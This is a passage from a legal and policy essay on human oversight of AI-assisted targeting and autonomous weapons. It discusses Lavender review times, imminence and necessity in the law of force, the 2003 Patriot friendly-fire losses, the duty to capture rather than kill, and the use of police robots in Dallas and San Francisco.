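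The army denied that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target.

Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it while identifying targets. They disagree about whether its output was in effect a list of people to kill, and about how much checking followed. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Just Security relies instead on reports that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

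Some accounts describe a more careful process. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, credits the Israeli army with procedural safeguards and a culture of using such systems critically. Mimran, a legal expert, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in team deliberations on the intelligence, risks, military benefit and legality of a target that a system had found. He was discussing Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, and commanders may have handled it differently from Lavender. Without access to the army's logs, outsiders can't establish the typical review time.

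The two explanations are also compatible. If commanders decided that Lavender was accurate enough and told officers to check only a few details, a 20-second review would be a policy, not a bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, attributing such failures to senior commanders who tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments on individual psychology can't detect the effect of such orders. An Israeli soldier who says in a survey that he distrusts the software may still approve its targets quickly in war if ordered to.

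The hours required give some support to the idea that short reviews, if they happened, were a choice. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At six minutes each it takes 3,700 hours, which forty reviewers on ten-hour shifts could finish in just over nine days. Qualified analysts may have been scarce, and six minutes might still be too little to establish that someone is a fighter. But a large army at war could probably have found more than 20 seconds per person if its commanders had thought it important.

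### Which remedies might work?

A cap on the number of targets is the most direct remedy. It should depend on the number of reviewers, so that a commander who wants more targets has to assign more reviewers. None of the experiments above varied the number of targets, so the case for a cap rests on calculating how much time reviewers would have for each target. Commanders can object that a cap might prevent them from striking a launcher before it fires on a city. An exception for urgent threats would solve that problem, as long as commanders did not classify most targets as urgent.

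Shereshevsky has a different reason to want fewer attacks. Humanitarian law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to attack all of them, and limited capacity used to restrict how many they attacked. In his illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. Among other responses, he and Yuval Shany suggest allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presuming such strikes unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Either rule would probably reduce the number of nominations worth reviewing, although an enemy might respond by hiding more soldiers among civilians.

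Commanders can also raise the minimum score a nomination needs to reach a reviewer. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* observes that debate about the duty to verify targets has focused on the operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. A higher minimum score would instead reduce the number of nominations they review, and probably the share that are wrong, but the software would miss more real targets.

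Mandatory reasons could help if they make the reviewer look at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A box in which the lieutenant types "matches profile" would therefore achieve little. It would be better for her to record what she thinks the truck is before the software shows its answer. If that takes 20 seconds, she has time for it when she gets six minutes per target, but it would take up more than half of a 36-second review.

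A second reviewer has a similar drawback, because the same four people would have only half as long for each check. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but that is unlikely. If both look at the same misleading picture, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second may defer to the first if she can see that he approved. The House bill's requirement for a second source is more promising, because it changes the evidence as well as the reviewer.

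Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for additional review. This directs time to hard cases, but only those the software flags, so it wouldn't help with a fire engine that the software labels a launcher with high confidence. Another bill, the WARP Act by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades its personnel's performance. Just Security notes that most of the bills require training but don't specify what it should teach about overreliance.

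A headquarters could test its reviewers by mixing false nominations, such as an ambulance labelled as a launcher, into the queue and counting how many they reject. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because the aid would no longer seem consistently right, but this is an inference from Lyell and Coiera's finding and has not been tested for targeting.

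A headquarters that planted 20 cases a day would have 200 after ten days. If reviewers caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The test would cover only the kinds of mistake the staff thought to plant, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases. The staff would also need a reliable way to stop an approved planted case from reaching a weapon. The commander could still use the results to set the cap. If reviewers catch nine in ten planted cases at 400 targets a day but only three in ten at 4,000, the commander has good evidence that 4,000 is too many.

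## Must the threat be imminent?

The law requires a threat to be imminent before police officers use lethal force, and usually before a state strikes first, but not ordinarily before soldiers attack enemy combatants. Even where the test applies, officials have used "imminent" to describe both threats that were seconds away and threats with no known date. Human authorisation is hardest when the threat is most immediate, because a missile can arrive before anyone has time to approve shooting it down.

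### When may a state strike first?

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still start from this formula, but the UN Charter has complicated it by preserving the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, notes that a number of scholars take this literally and think a state must wait for the attack. Others would let a state act against an imminent attack.

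Shooting down a missile in flight is much less controversial. The attack began when the enemy launched the missile, so the defender is not striking first, even though the missile has not landed yet.

Some later readings of imminence are looser than Webster's. In 2005 the London institute Chatham House published principles under which imminence must reflect "the wider circumstances of the threat", not time alone. This idea is sensible because the last chance to stop an attack may come well before the attack itself. If a submarine is about to leave port with orders to fire its missiles, the defender may not find it again once it has dived. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 had gone much further and defended action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", a standard that seems to exclude few, if any, serious threats.

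Kleczkowska argues that no state should let an autonomous weapon strike first under any of these readings. Its programmers would have to specify in advance what counts as a threat, what data the weapon should use, and how it should establish that nothing short of force would work. They cannot foresee every situation even when programming a response to an attack in progress, and programming a strike against a future attack would be harder still. The strike might also start a war that no government had decided on, though she thinks the state would still be responsible for it. She expects states to use software to assess the threat and to leave the authorisation to a human. That seems right, especially since governments disagree about what the software should look for.

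### Police officers and soldiers

The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the use of firearms let police officers shoot in defence against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury". As Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out, they also allow firearms to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger. The arrest clause does not clearly require an attack to be near, but the principles permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life, General Comment 36, more explicitly limits potentially lethal force in policing to protection against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. For instance, officers may not use such force to stop a prisoner's escape unless the prisoner poses a serious and imminent threat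 to others.

The Pentagon's standing rules of engagement let US troops defend themselves against a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against them, and against hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. If a truck accelerates towards a checkpoint and its driver ignores a signal to stop, a sentry might conclude that he is about to attack, even though he has not yet done so. The rules let troops of any rank make that judgement on the facts they know at the time. They also state that "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", which gives the sentry more latitude than Webster's formula would.

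These rules on self-defence do not limit ordinary combat. Once a US commander with the necessary authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. Humanitarian law permits this because armies fight as organisations, and a soldier who is asleep tonight may fire rockets tomorrow. If attackers had to wait for an imminent threat, they could not shell a supply depot or ambush a column on the march. A drone that hunts rocket launchers therefore does not have to establish that a launcher's crew is about to fire.

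If a civilian may be taking part in hostilities, an attacker has to know what the person is doing now. This is closer to an imminence test but not the same, because a man laying a mine is a lawful target even if no vehicle will pass for a week.

The United States interpreted imminence most broadly in its policy on drone strikes. In May 2013 the Obama administration announced that, outside areas of active hostilities, it would use lethal force only against a person who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. This was a restriction, since the administration believed it was at war with al-Qaeda and could lawfully attack its fighters without an imminent threat. However, the word "continuing" removed most of the time limit. In a paper leaked earlier that year, on killing US citizens who were senior al-Qaeda leaders, the Justice Department had already said that the government did not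 need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Someone who regularly planned attacks could therefore pose an imminent threat even between plots.

The government argued that terrorists plan in secret, and that officials might find one only once, months before the attack they hoped to prevent. But without a time limit, nobody can use an imminence test to decide when they may shoot. The test then identifies only a kind of person, much as a uniform does, and a police officer who used it that way would be breaking the law.

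### Missiles and people

A ship's radar can measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to impact, and each new measurement improves the estimate. If the object is a missile heading for the ship, deciding whether the threat is imminent requires no further interpretation.

Intent can't be measured directly, so the sentry at the checkpoint infers it from the truck's speed, the driver's face and perhaps a warning she heard that morning. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would do this badly, because it may misread tone of voice or expression, and because people who face an armed robot may not know how to behave. A frightened man might run, and the robot might classify running as a threat. But sentries also shoot frightened people by mistake, and Human Rights Watch is making a prediction when it says that no machine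 is likely to read people as well as a human does. Its argument about how people behave seems stronger, since better cameras would not show a civilian how to behave around a robot.

A different mistake is to treat a prediction that someone is dangerous as evidence that he is about to attack. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) describes how armies came to target individuals by their "pattern of life", meaning their movements, contacts, family relations and money transfers. US forces in Afghanistan collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people between 2004 and 2011, roughly one in six men of fighting age. Such data can help show that a man belongs to an armed group, which may be enough to make him a lawful target in a war, but it is little help in predicting what he will do in the next hour.

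Suppose software correctly predicts a 90% chance that a man will take part in one attack during the coming year, with every day equally likely. The chance that he will attack today is 0.9/365, or about one in 400. An officer who sees "threat: 90%" on a screen may think an attack is close, but the score doesn't show when in the year it would happen. Under a policy that allows lethal force against "continuing" threats, the 90% might be enough to justify killing him. In policing, it would justify watching or investigating him, but not shooting him.

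### Fifty-eight seconds or three

With a missile the difficulty is time. Suppose a ship's radar detects one at 25 km. The software takes 10 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must launch 15 seconds before impact. Whatever remains is the time in which a human can decide:

decision time = distance ÷ speed − 10 seconds − 15 seconds

| Distance at detection | Speed | Time to impact | Time left for a human |
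|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 25 km | 600 m/s | 42 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 50 km | 900 m/s | 56 seconds | 31 seconds |

An officer with 58 seconds can check whether a friendly aircraft is due on that bearing and ask another ship what it sees, but with three seconds she can only press a button. If the missile is travelling at 1,000 m/s, she has no time, because classification and launch use up the whole 25 seconds. Faster software would help only a little. If it classified the 900 m/s missile in one second instead of ten, she would have about 12 seconds, whereas detecting the missile at 50 km would give her 31. Ships often cannot detect missiles that far away, because those that skim the sea stay below the horizon until they are close.

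When several missiles arrive together, there is less time to decide on each shot. If four arrive at 300 m/s and one officer has to approve every shot, she has less than 15 seconds per decision.

As a threat becomes more imminent, the case for force grows stronger and a human has less time to approve it. A threat that meets Webster's formula by leaving "no moment for deliberation" also leaves no time for authorisation. If a rule allowed force only against truly imminent threats and also required a human to approve each shot, permission would sometimes come too late for the crew to defend itself.

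### Approving the defence in advance

The usual answer is to authorise a class of targets beforehand, limited to incoming weapons. US policy and some of the bills in Congress therefore exempt defences against these weapons from some or all of their requirements. A ship's captain can decide without hurry whether to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic.

The case for this exception rests on more than speed. A missile has nobody aboard, so destroying it ordinarily kills no one, while failing to destroy it may kill a whole crew. The enemy has already attacked, so nobody has to guess at intent. The target also comes to the weapon, which limits where the weapon can do harm. None of this is true of a drone that searches for rocket launchers, even if it has to attack just as quickly once it finds one.

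The balance changes when the object being defended is a machine. Phillips recounts the scholar Heather Roff's argument that an attack threatening only robots does little more than property damage, which cannot justify lethal force in reply. He answers that a state may still defend its territory, whatever happens to the robots. His answer is reasonable for wars, but Roff's worry applies well to a single shot. The navy loses a boat if an uncrewed patrol boat wrongly holds its fire, whereas people die if it wrongly fires at a crewed aircraft. The Pentagon's directive nevertheless exempts the supervised defence of both crewed and uncrewed vessels from senior review.

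Kleczkowska considers the legality of interceptors "indisputable" because they react to an attack already under way. That holds only when the object is an attacking weapon. An interceptor detects only that an object's speed, course and other features match a profile. The captain has in effect authorised it to shoot at whatever looks like a missile on radar, which sometimes includes aircraft.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

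The two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq show how this can happen. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew shot it down, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. US Central Command found that the battery's crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

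The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what went wrong:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge with a friendly code, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could have used a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it.
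- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide, close to the 58 seconds in the slower case above. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the jet was about 16 miles (26 km) from the battery when the missile hit it. The time was not enough because the crew had nothing to check the computer's classification against. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This counts against Kleczkowska's view that human involvement after activation can hardly mitigate earlier mistakes, because a pause might well have saved two lives even though the programmers' mistake was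 already in the computer.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added something like a human approval. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed on 2 April. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. By his account, radar interference produced a false track that the system took for a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile where it was sent, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

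Central Command gave a simpler account, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). In both accounts a person made a decision before the launch, though in Hawley's the officer authorised an attack without knowing it.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

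Patriot made few mistakes relative to the number of aircraft it could have shot at. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

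Both figures are correct, but a person approving a shot needs the second. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate can make false alarms a large share of all alarms. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. In a heavy attack on a ship far from any friendly aircraft, the same software might be right nearly every time it reported a missile.

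Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from a system built for something like that second case. Hawley traces the mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that would have intercepted them at the edge of space, where little else flies. The army moved it into lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley had advised against relying on the automatic mode as early as 1992. He still supports automatic fire against a saturation attack, in which there are too many missiles for human operators to keep up.

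A human can misread a radar track as badly as a computer, particularly when real missiles have been arriving all evening, so it does not follow that a human should approve every shot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets in the Red Sea and hit one, after the ship's crew had mistaken that jet for a Houthi cruise missile, The War Zone reported. The captain made the decision, which the Navy's investigation called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that almost five minutes passed without a ceasefire order even after someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us".

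### Limits that might help

A narrower target profile is the easiest safeguard to adopt. If the Patriot computer had been programmed to identify only missiles that Iraq might have fired, the Tornado might not have matched. But a narrower profile could also let an unexpected weapon through.

The software already computes the time to impact, so it could also require a human decision when more than 30 seconds remain and fire by itself only when there is less. In the example, an officer would have to approve the shot at the 300 m/s missile but not the one at the 900 m/s missile. Waiting for approval may leave no time for a second interceptor if the first misses. The Tornado's case shows that the officer also needs a way to check the target during her 58 seconds, such as a working radio and a list of returning aircraft.

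Staffing a console does not ensure human control. Hawley found that Patriot had long required "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined it and officials could in practice satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the controls. An army general told Hawley's laboratory that the operator's job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, though he thinks longer training with difficult cases would help. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions.

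The crudest limit is to withdraw a unit's authority to fire on its own decision. After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled air defence in the theatre, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the order largely stopped Patriot from being used in the war. It did no harm mainly because Iraq fired nothing more that Patriot was needed to intercept.

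Advance authorisation is therefore easiest to defend when the threat is fast, the profile is narrow and few crewed aircraft are nearby. Current proposals address only some of these conditions. The HALO Act's stricter rule for populated firing zones would not apply over unpopulated ground, even with many aircraft overhead, as there were when the Tornado flew home over the desert.

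## Must killing be necessary?

Police officers may kill only if nothing less would protect life. Even an imminent threat does not always make killing necessary, because an officer facing a man with a knife may be able to step behind a car and keep talking. Soldiers may ordinarily kill enemy combatants without first trying to capture them, although some lawyers think they must capture them when that would clearly work and add no risk. Whoever judges whether killing is necessary has to know what else would work, and a weapon that can only explode offers few alternatives.

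### Three rules that share a word

The strictest rule is last resort, which comes from human rights law. Human Rights Watch quotes the UN's standards for police, under which officers may use force only if other means "remain ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". An officer therefore need not try every alternative first, but must have a reason to think the untried ones would fail. The standards also encourage states to give officers protective equipment and less-lethal weapons, and to train them in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. Officers equipped only with pistols will more often find that no other means would work.

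Military necessity is a much looser idea. A British military manual, quoted in the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), defines it as the force required to make the enemy submit as early as possible "with the minimum expenditure of life and resources". This standard applies to the war as a whole, so even a sleeping soldier can be a lawful target. Military necessity has always both permitted and restrained violence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) traces the idea through the Lieber Code, issued to the Union army in 1863, during the American Civil War. The code allowed soldiers to destroy the "life or limb of armed enemies" but banned inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge.

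The third rule, if it exists, lies between these two. It would require soldiers in an armed conflict to capture an enemy rather than kill him when capture is feasible.

### May soldiers kill someone they could capture?

The ICRC wrote its guidance mainly about civilians who take part in fighting and members of armed groups. Section IX provides that force against people who have lost their protection from attack "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The reasoning is that losing this protection under humanitarian law does not entitle others to kill a person without further thought. The ICRC also denies that there is a duty to capture in all circumstances, and it does not expect soldiers to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive.

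The guidance would change little in a battle between two large armies, but it matters more as the attacker gains control of the area. One of its examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an air force by phone. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, so the other side may attack him. But if that side firmly controls the neighbourhood, its soldiers may be able to arrest him at no extra risk, in which case the ICRC thinks they should.

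The experts whom the ICRC consulted disagreed about whether soldiers must capture a lawful target rather than kill him when capture is possible. None of them claimed that soldiers must accept more risk to save an enemy's life, or that soldiers may kill when there is manifestly no military need to.

Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, defends a limited duty on firmer legal grounds. He relies on two articles of Additional Protocol I, one banning superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering and the other protecting people who are hors de combat. In a post on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he called his rule the "lesser evil" rule and said it applies, for example, when capture would be equally effective and would put none of the attacker's forces at risk. His hypothetical cases are deliberately extreme. In one, special forces find an enemy commander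 in the shower with his back to them and shoot him in the head. In another, a platoon with plenty of time drops grenades on a fighter stuck at the bottom of a well.

Goodman argues that without such a rule, governments could kill a man they could easily arrest because a prisoner would embarrass them diplomatically, or because they had nowhere convenient to hold him. These reasons have nothing to do with defeating an enemy, and it's hard to see why a law based on military necessity should permit killing for them.

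Goodman's critics answer that he has confused good policy with law, which Corn, Blank and colleagues call a "dangerous conflation" in *Capture Instead of Kill*. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) objects that one of the authorities he cites was discussing weapons that make death inevitable after the battle, not the choice between killing and capturing.

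W. Hays Parks, a retired US colonel and a leading authority on the law of war, took part in most of the ICRC's consultations and then withdrew his support. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* summarises his objections. On the traditional view, the law already treats attacking a combatant as militarily necessary, so a soldier need not establish necessity for each one. The treaty article that requires a "definite military advantage" covers objects, not people. Parks also argued from ballistics that soldiers cannot apply force in careful steps, because even high-velocity rounds often fail to stop a man, and a soldier who hesitates to use less force may die.

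Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the law of war, also took part but withdrew his name after reading the final draft, as he recounts in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010). In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), he replies to Goodman that existing law contains no duty to wound or capture. But he would treat a fighter whom the enemy has "effectively captured" as hors de combat, even if nobody has handcuffed him yet, which would often produce the same result as Goodman's rule.

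The critics seem right about current law. Goodman accepts that no treaty explicitly states the duty, and armies that prefer capture can say they do so by choice. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected the ICRC's position. However, Parks's warning about hesitation does not apply to Goodman's cases, because neither the man in the shower nor the man in the well can hurt anyone who waits.

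The remaining disagreement is narrow. Under all of these views, a drone may attack the crew of three with a rocket launcher if they are on a hill in enemy territory. Now suppose the army has retaken the valley, the crew has run out of rockets and fuel, and they are asleep in a farmhouse that a patrol has surrounded. The ICRC and Goodman would require capture if it put the patrol in no more danger. Schmitt might regard the crew as effectively captured. Parks would presumably ask only whether they were enemy combatants who had not surrendered. If a commander ordered a drone strike on the farmhouse because it was simpler than sending in the patrol, the order would be lawful only under Parks's view, and perhaps Schmitt's.

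### What someone has to work out

Where necessity applies, the decision-maker has to list the alternatives, estimate whether each would work and at what risk, and choose the least harmful one that suffices. Suppose a man with a rifle has barricaded himself in an empty shop, and the police put these (invented) figures on their options:

| Option | Chance that the man dies | Chance that someone else dies |
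|---|---|---|
| Wait and negotiate | 5% | 10% |
| Tear gas | 10% | 7% |
| Kill him | 95% | 1% |

Software could suggest alternatives to killing, but mainly ones its designers foresaw. A negotiator who has spent an hour on the phone with a man may learn that he wants to speak to his sister, which creates a new option.

Some of the estimates suit a computer well, such as whether a bullet would pass through the shop's wall or how long a drone can stay overhead before it needs a new battery. The 10% in the first row depends instead on whether the man will calm down, and the best evidence for that is what he says and how he says it. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could. That may be too pessimistic about conversation, since language models already talk fluently for hours. Gaining the man's trust is probably harder. A negotiator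 can promise that nobody will shoot if he comes out with empty hands, but the man has to believe that the negotiator can make the officers outside keep that promise.

The choice depends on what "suffices" means. If the police accept a 10% risk to others, they should wait. If they accept no more than 8%, they should use tear gas, and if they accept no more than 5%, they should kill him. The law doesn't set this percentage. Adding up the expected deaths doesn't avoid the problem either. If every life counts equally, waiting leads to 0.15 expected deaths and killing to 0.96. Killing is better than waiting only if the man's life counts for less than a tenth of anyone else's. A program can apply any weight its designers give it, but a human has to choose the weight and answer for it.

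The figures also change by the minute. If the man starts shooting through the window at a crowd, waiting becomes far more dangerous, and a chief who gave or refused approval an hour earlier was judging a different situation.

### Proportionality

Force is necessary if no less harmful means would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if the aim is worth the harm. Police must meet both requirements, and both protect the suspect. If police could stop a fleeing car thief only by shooting him, shooting would be necessary to catch him but still disproportionate, because a car is not worth a life.

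In an armed conflict, proportionality protects only civilians and their property, so it covers the family next door but not the launcher's three crew members. An attack can therefore be necessary but disproportionate, or proportionate but unnecessary. If only a heavy bomb can destroy a launcher parked beside a block of flats, the bomb is necessary, but using it may still be unlawful because it would kill forty residents. An attack on the crew asleep in the farmhouse may harm no civilians, which would make it proportionate even if a patrol could have arrested them.

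Software can help estimate the civilian harm from a strike, including the blast radius and how many people are likely to be at home at three in the morning. It cannot determine how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify, because there is no agreed way to weigh the two and the launcher's military value depends on the commander's plans. Destroying it may matter a great deal on the night before an offensive and hardly at all on the night before a ceasefire. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings quoted by Human Rights Watch, thought robots were good at quantitative questions but limited in making the "qualitative assessments" that dealing with human life often requires.

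Saxon concludes that humans should decide whenever military necessity and humanity conflict. He would not insist on human involvement in more instinctive action, such as close-quarters combat. That exception is awkward because Goodman's commander in the shower dies at close quarters, where a soldier may suddenly find he can take a man prisoner.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not rule out that machines might one day assess proportionality more accurately than people do. A commander could also make that judgement in advance, for instance by allowing a drone to attack launchers only where it expects no civilian deaths. A limit this strict seems acceptable. A higher limit, such as five deaths for each launcher, is much harder to defend, because it is justified only while a launcher is worth what the commander thought when the drone took off.

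### A machine has no life to lose

Soldiers and police officers often shoot because they may die if they wait. A machine has no life to lose, so it could hold its fire, give a warning or accept damage where a person could not. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long cited this as one reason armed robots might behave better than soldiers.

A robot could give the sentry who sees a truck accelerating towards her checkpoint more time to decide whether to shoot. If the robot guards a barrier 200 metres ahead of the soldiers and the truck is travelling at 15 metres per second, the robot can let the truck smash through it and the soldiers will still have about 13 seconds to see whether the driver brakes. A driver who was merely confused would survive, although the army would lose the robot.

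Expendability also bears on the dispute about capture. The ICRC and Goodman both excuse soldiers from capturing an enemy if it would put them in more danger. Israel's High Court, in its 2006 ruling on targeted killing, went further and required forces to use any less harmful means available against a civilian taking part in hostilities, unless arrest would pose too great a risk to soldiers' lives. If machines take over the dangerous part of an arrest, these excuses apply less often. An army that accepted the duty would then have to capture more people as its robots improved. None of the three wrote with robots in mind, but the conclusion follows from the conditions they set.

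A machine can be required to capture someone rather than kill them only if it can make the arrest. A loitering drone can attack or keep circling, but it cannot hold a prisoner, so soldiers have to go in, which again puts human lives at risk. Waiting helps only if the soldiers arrive before the drone runs out of fuel.

Machines also protect people. If the launcher is about to fire on a city, each minute that the drone waits puts residents in danger. The same is true if the robot at the barrier stands beside a crowded market and the truck may be carrying a bomb. Self-defence no longer justifies force in these cases, but defence of others is as strong a justification as ever. A commander could reasonably order a robot never to kill merely to save itself and still let it, or its operator, use force to protect people.

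Armies would have some reason to resist even that order. Enemy fighters who knew about it could walk up to the robots and wreck them, or steal them and study their software. But a robot can retreat, sound an alarm or destroy its own memory, and in a war its owners can still attack the fighters as combatants. The order would matter most when robots face civilians, such as a crowd throwing stones at a patrol robot.

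The lack of non-lethal equipment does not fully excuse a killing, because someone decided what the machine would carry. Goodman suggests that a duty to avoid unnecessary killing might apply more strictly to planners than to soldiers in combat. His example is a commander who sends troops armed only with machine guns to clear unarmed civilians off a bridge. An official who buys a patrol robot with a rifle and no loudspeaker has done something similar. If the robot later has no alternative to shooting, a reviewer should also examine the decision to buy it with that equipment.

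Even a machine that can safely wait will do so only if someone has designed it to. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers, and Orwell did not shoot, though the law allowed it, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law permits against every lawful target they find. They concede that weapons programmed to show restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons. If they are right, autonomous weapons may not use their greatest advantage over a frightened soldier, which is the ability to wait.

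### Police robots

Police robots raise the question most directly, because the strict rule applies and the officers are often out of danger. On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. Negotiators talked to him for about two hours, during which he claimed to have planted bombs. The police fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

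Officers steered the robot, which was not autonomous, and the police chief, David Brown, approved the plan. He said that other options would have exposed his officers to "grave danger", and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. Humans fully authorised the killing, but that does not establish whether it was necessary.

Brown was surely right that officers should not have rushed Johnson. But the robot that delivered the bomb could have delivered something else, perhaps gas or a phone, without risking an officer. The police also had him cornered, so they could have kept waiting. However, he was armed, he had just killed five people, he said he wanted to kill more, and the bombs he spoke of might have been real. A reasonable commander might have decided either way. The justification is weakest where it compares the bomb only with an assault by officers, because last resort requires a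 comparison with every workable alternative.

American constitutional law sets a less demanding standard. Courts judge whether an officer's use of force was reasonable in the circumstances, and generally do not require the least harmful means. Since 2020, a stricter California statute has allowed officers to use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend human life.

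San Francisco had to write a policy on police robots because California requires local elected bodies to approve police forces' military equipment. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill with remotely controlled robots. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to the robots but might send one in with explosives. The policy allowed lethal use only if lives were at imminent risk and officers had either tried other force or de-escalation or concluded that these would not subdue the suspect. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise it. A week later, after protests, the board voted by the same margin to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

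The wording of the first version was close to the UN standards, which also don't require officers to try methods that have no prospect of working. Its supporters could fairly ask why a rule that is acceptable for rifles should not also apply to robots. One answer is that officers can do little to limit the harm from an explosive, since they cannot aim it at a leg or stop halfway. Another is that distance makes it easier to conclude that nothing else will work. However, an officer who is safe behind a screen has less reason to panic, and the robot's camera may show him that the suspect has put down his gun.

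International bodies have been firmer about fully autonomous weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee stated in 2020 that police at an assembly must never use such weapons, which could apply lethal force "without meaningful human intervention". Maina Kiai and Heyns, both UN rapporteurs at the time, wrote in 2016 that officers at assemblies must stay personally in control of the release of force. An officer who detonates a bomb remotely, as in Dallas, would meet that condition, so banning only autonomous weapons would leave San Francisco's question open.

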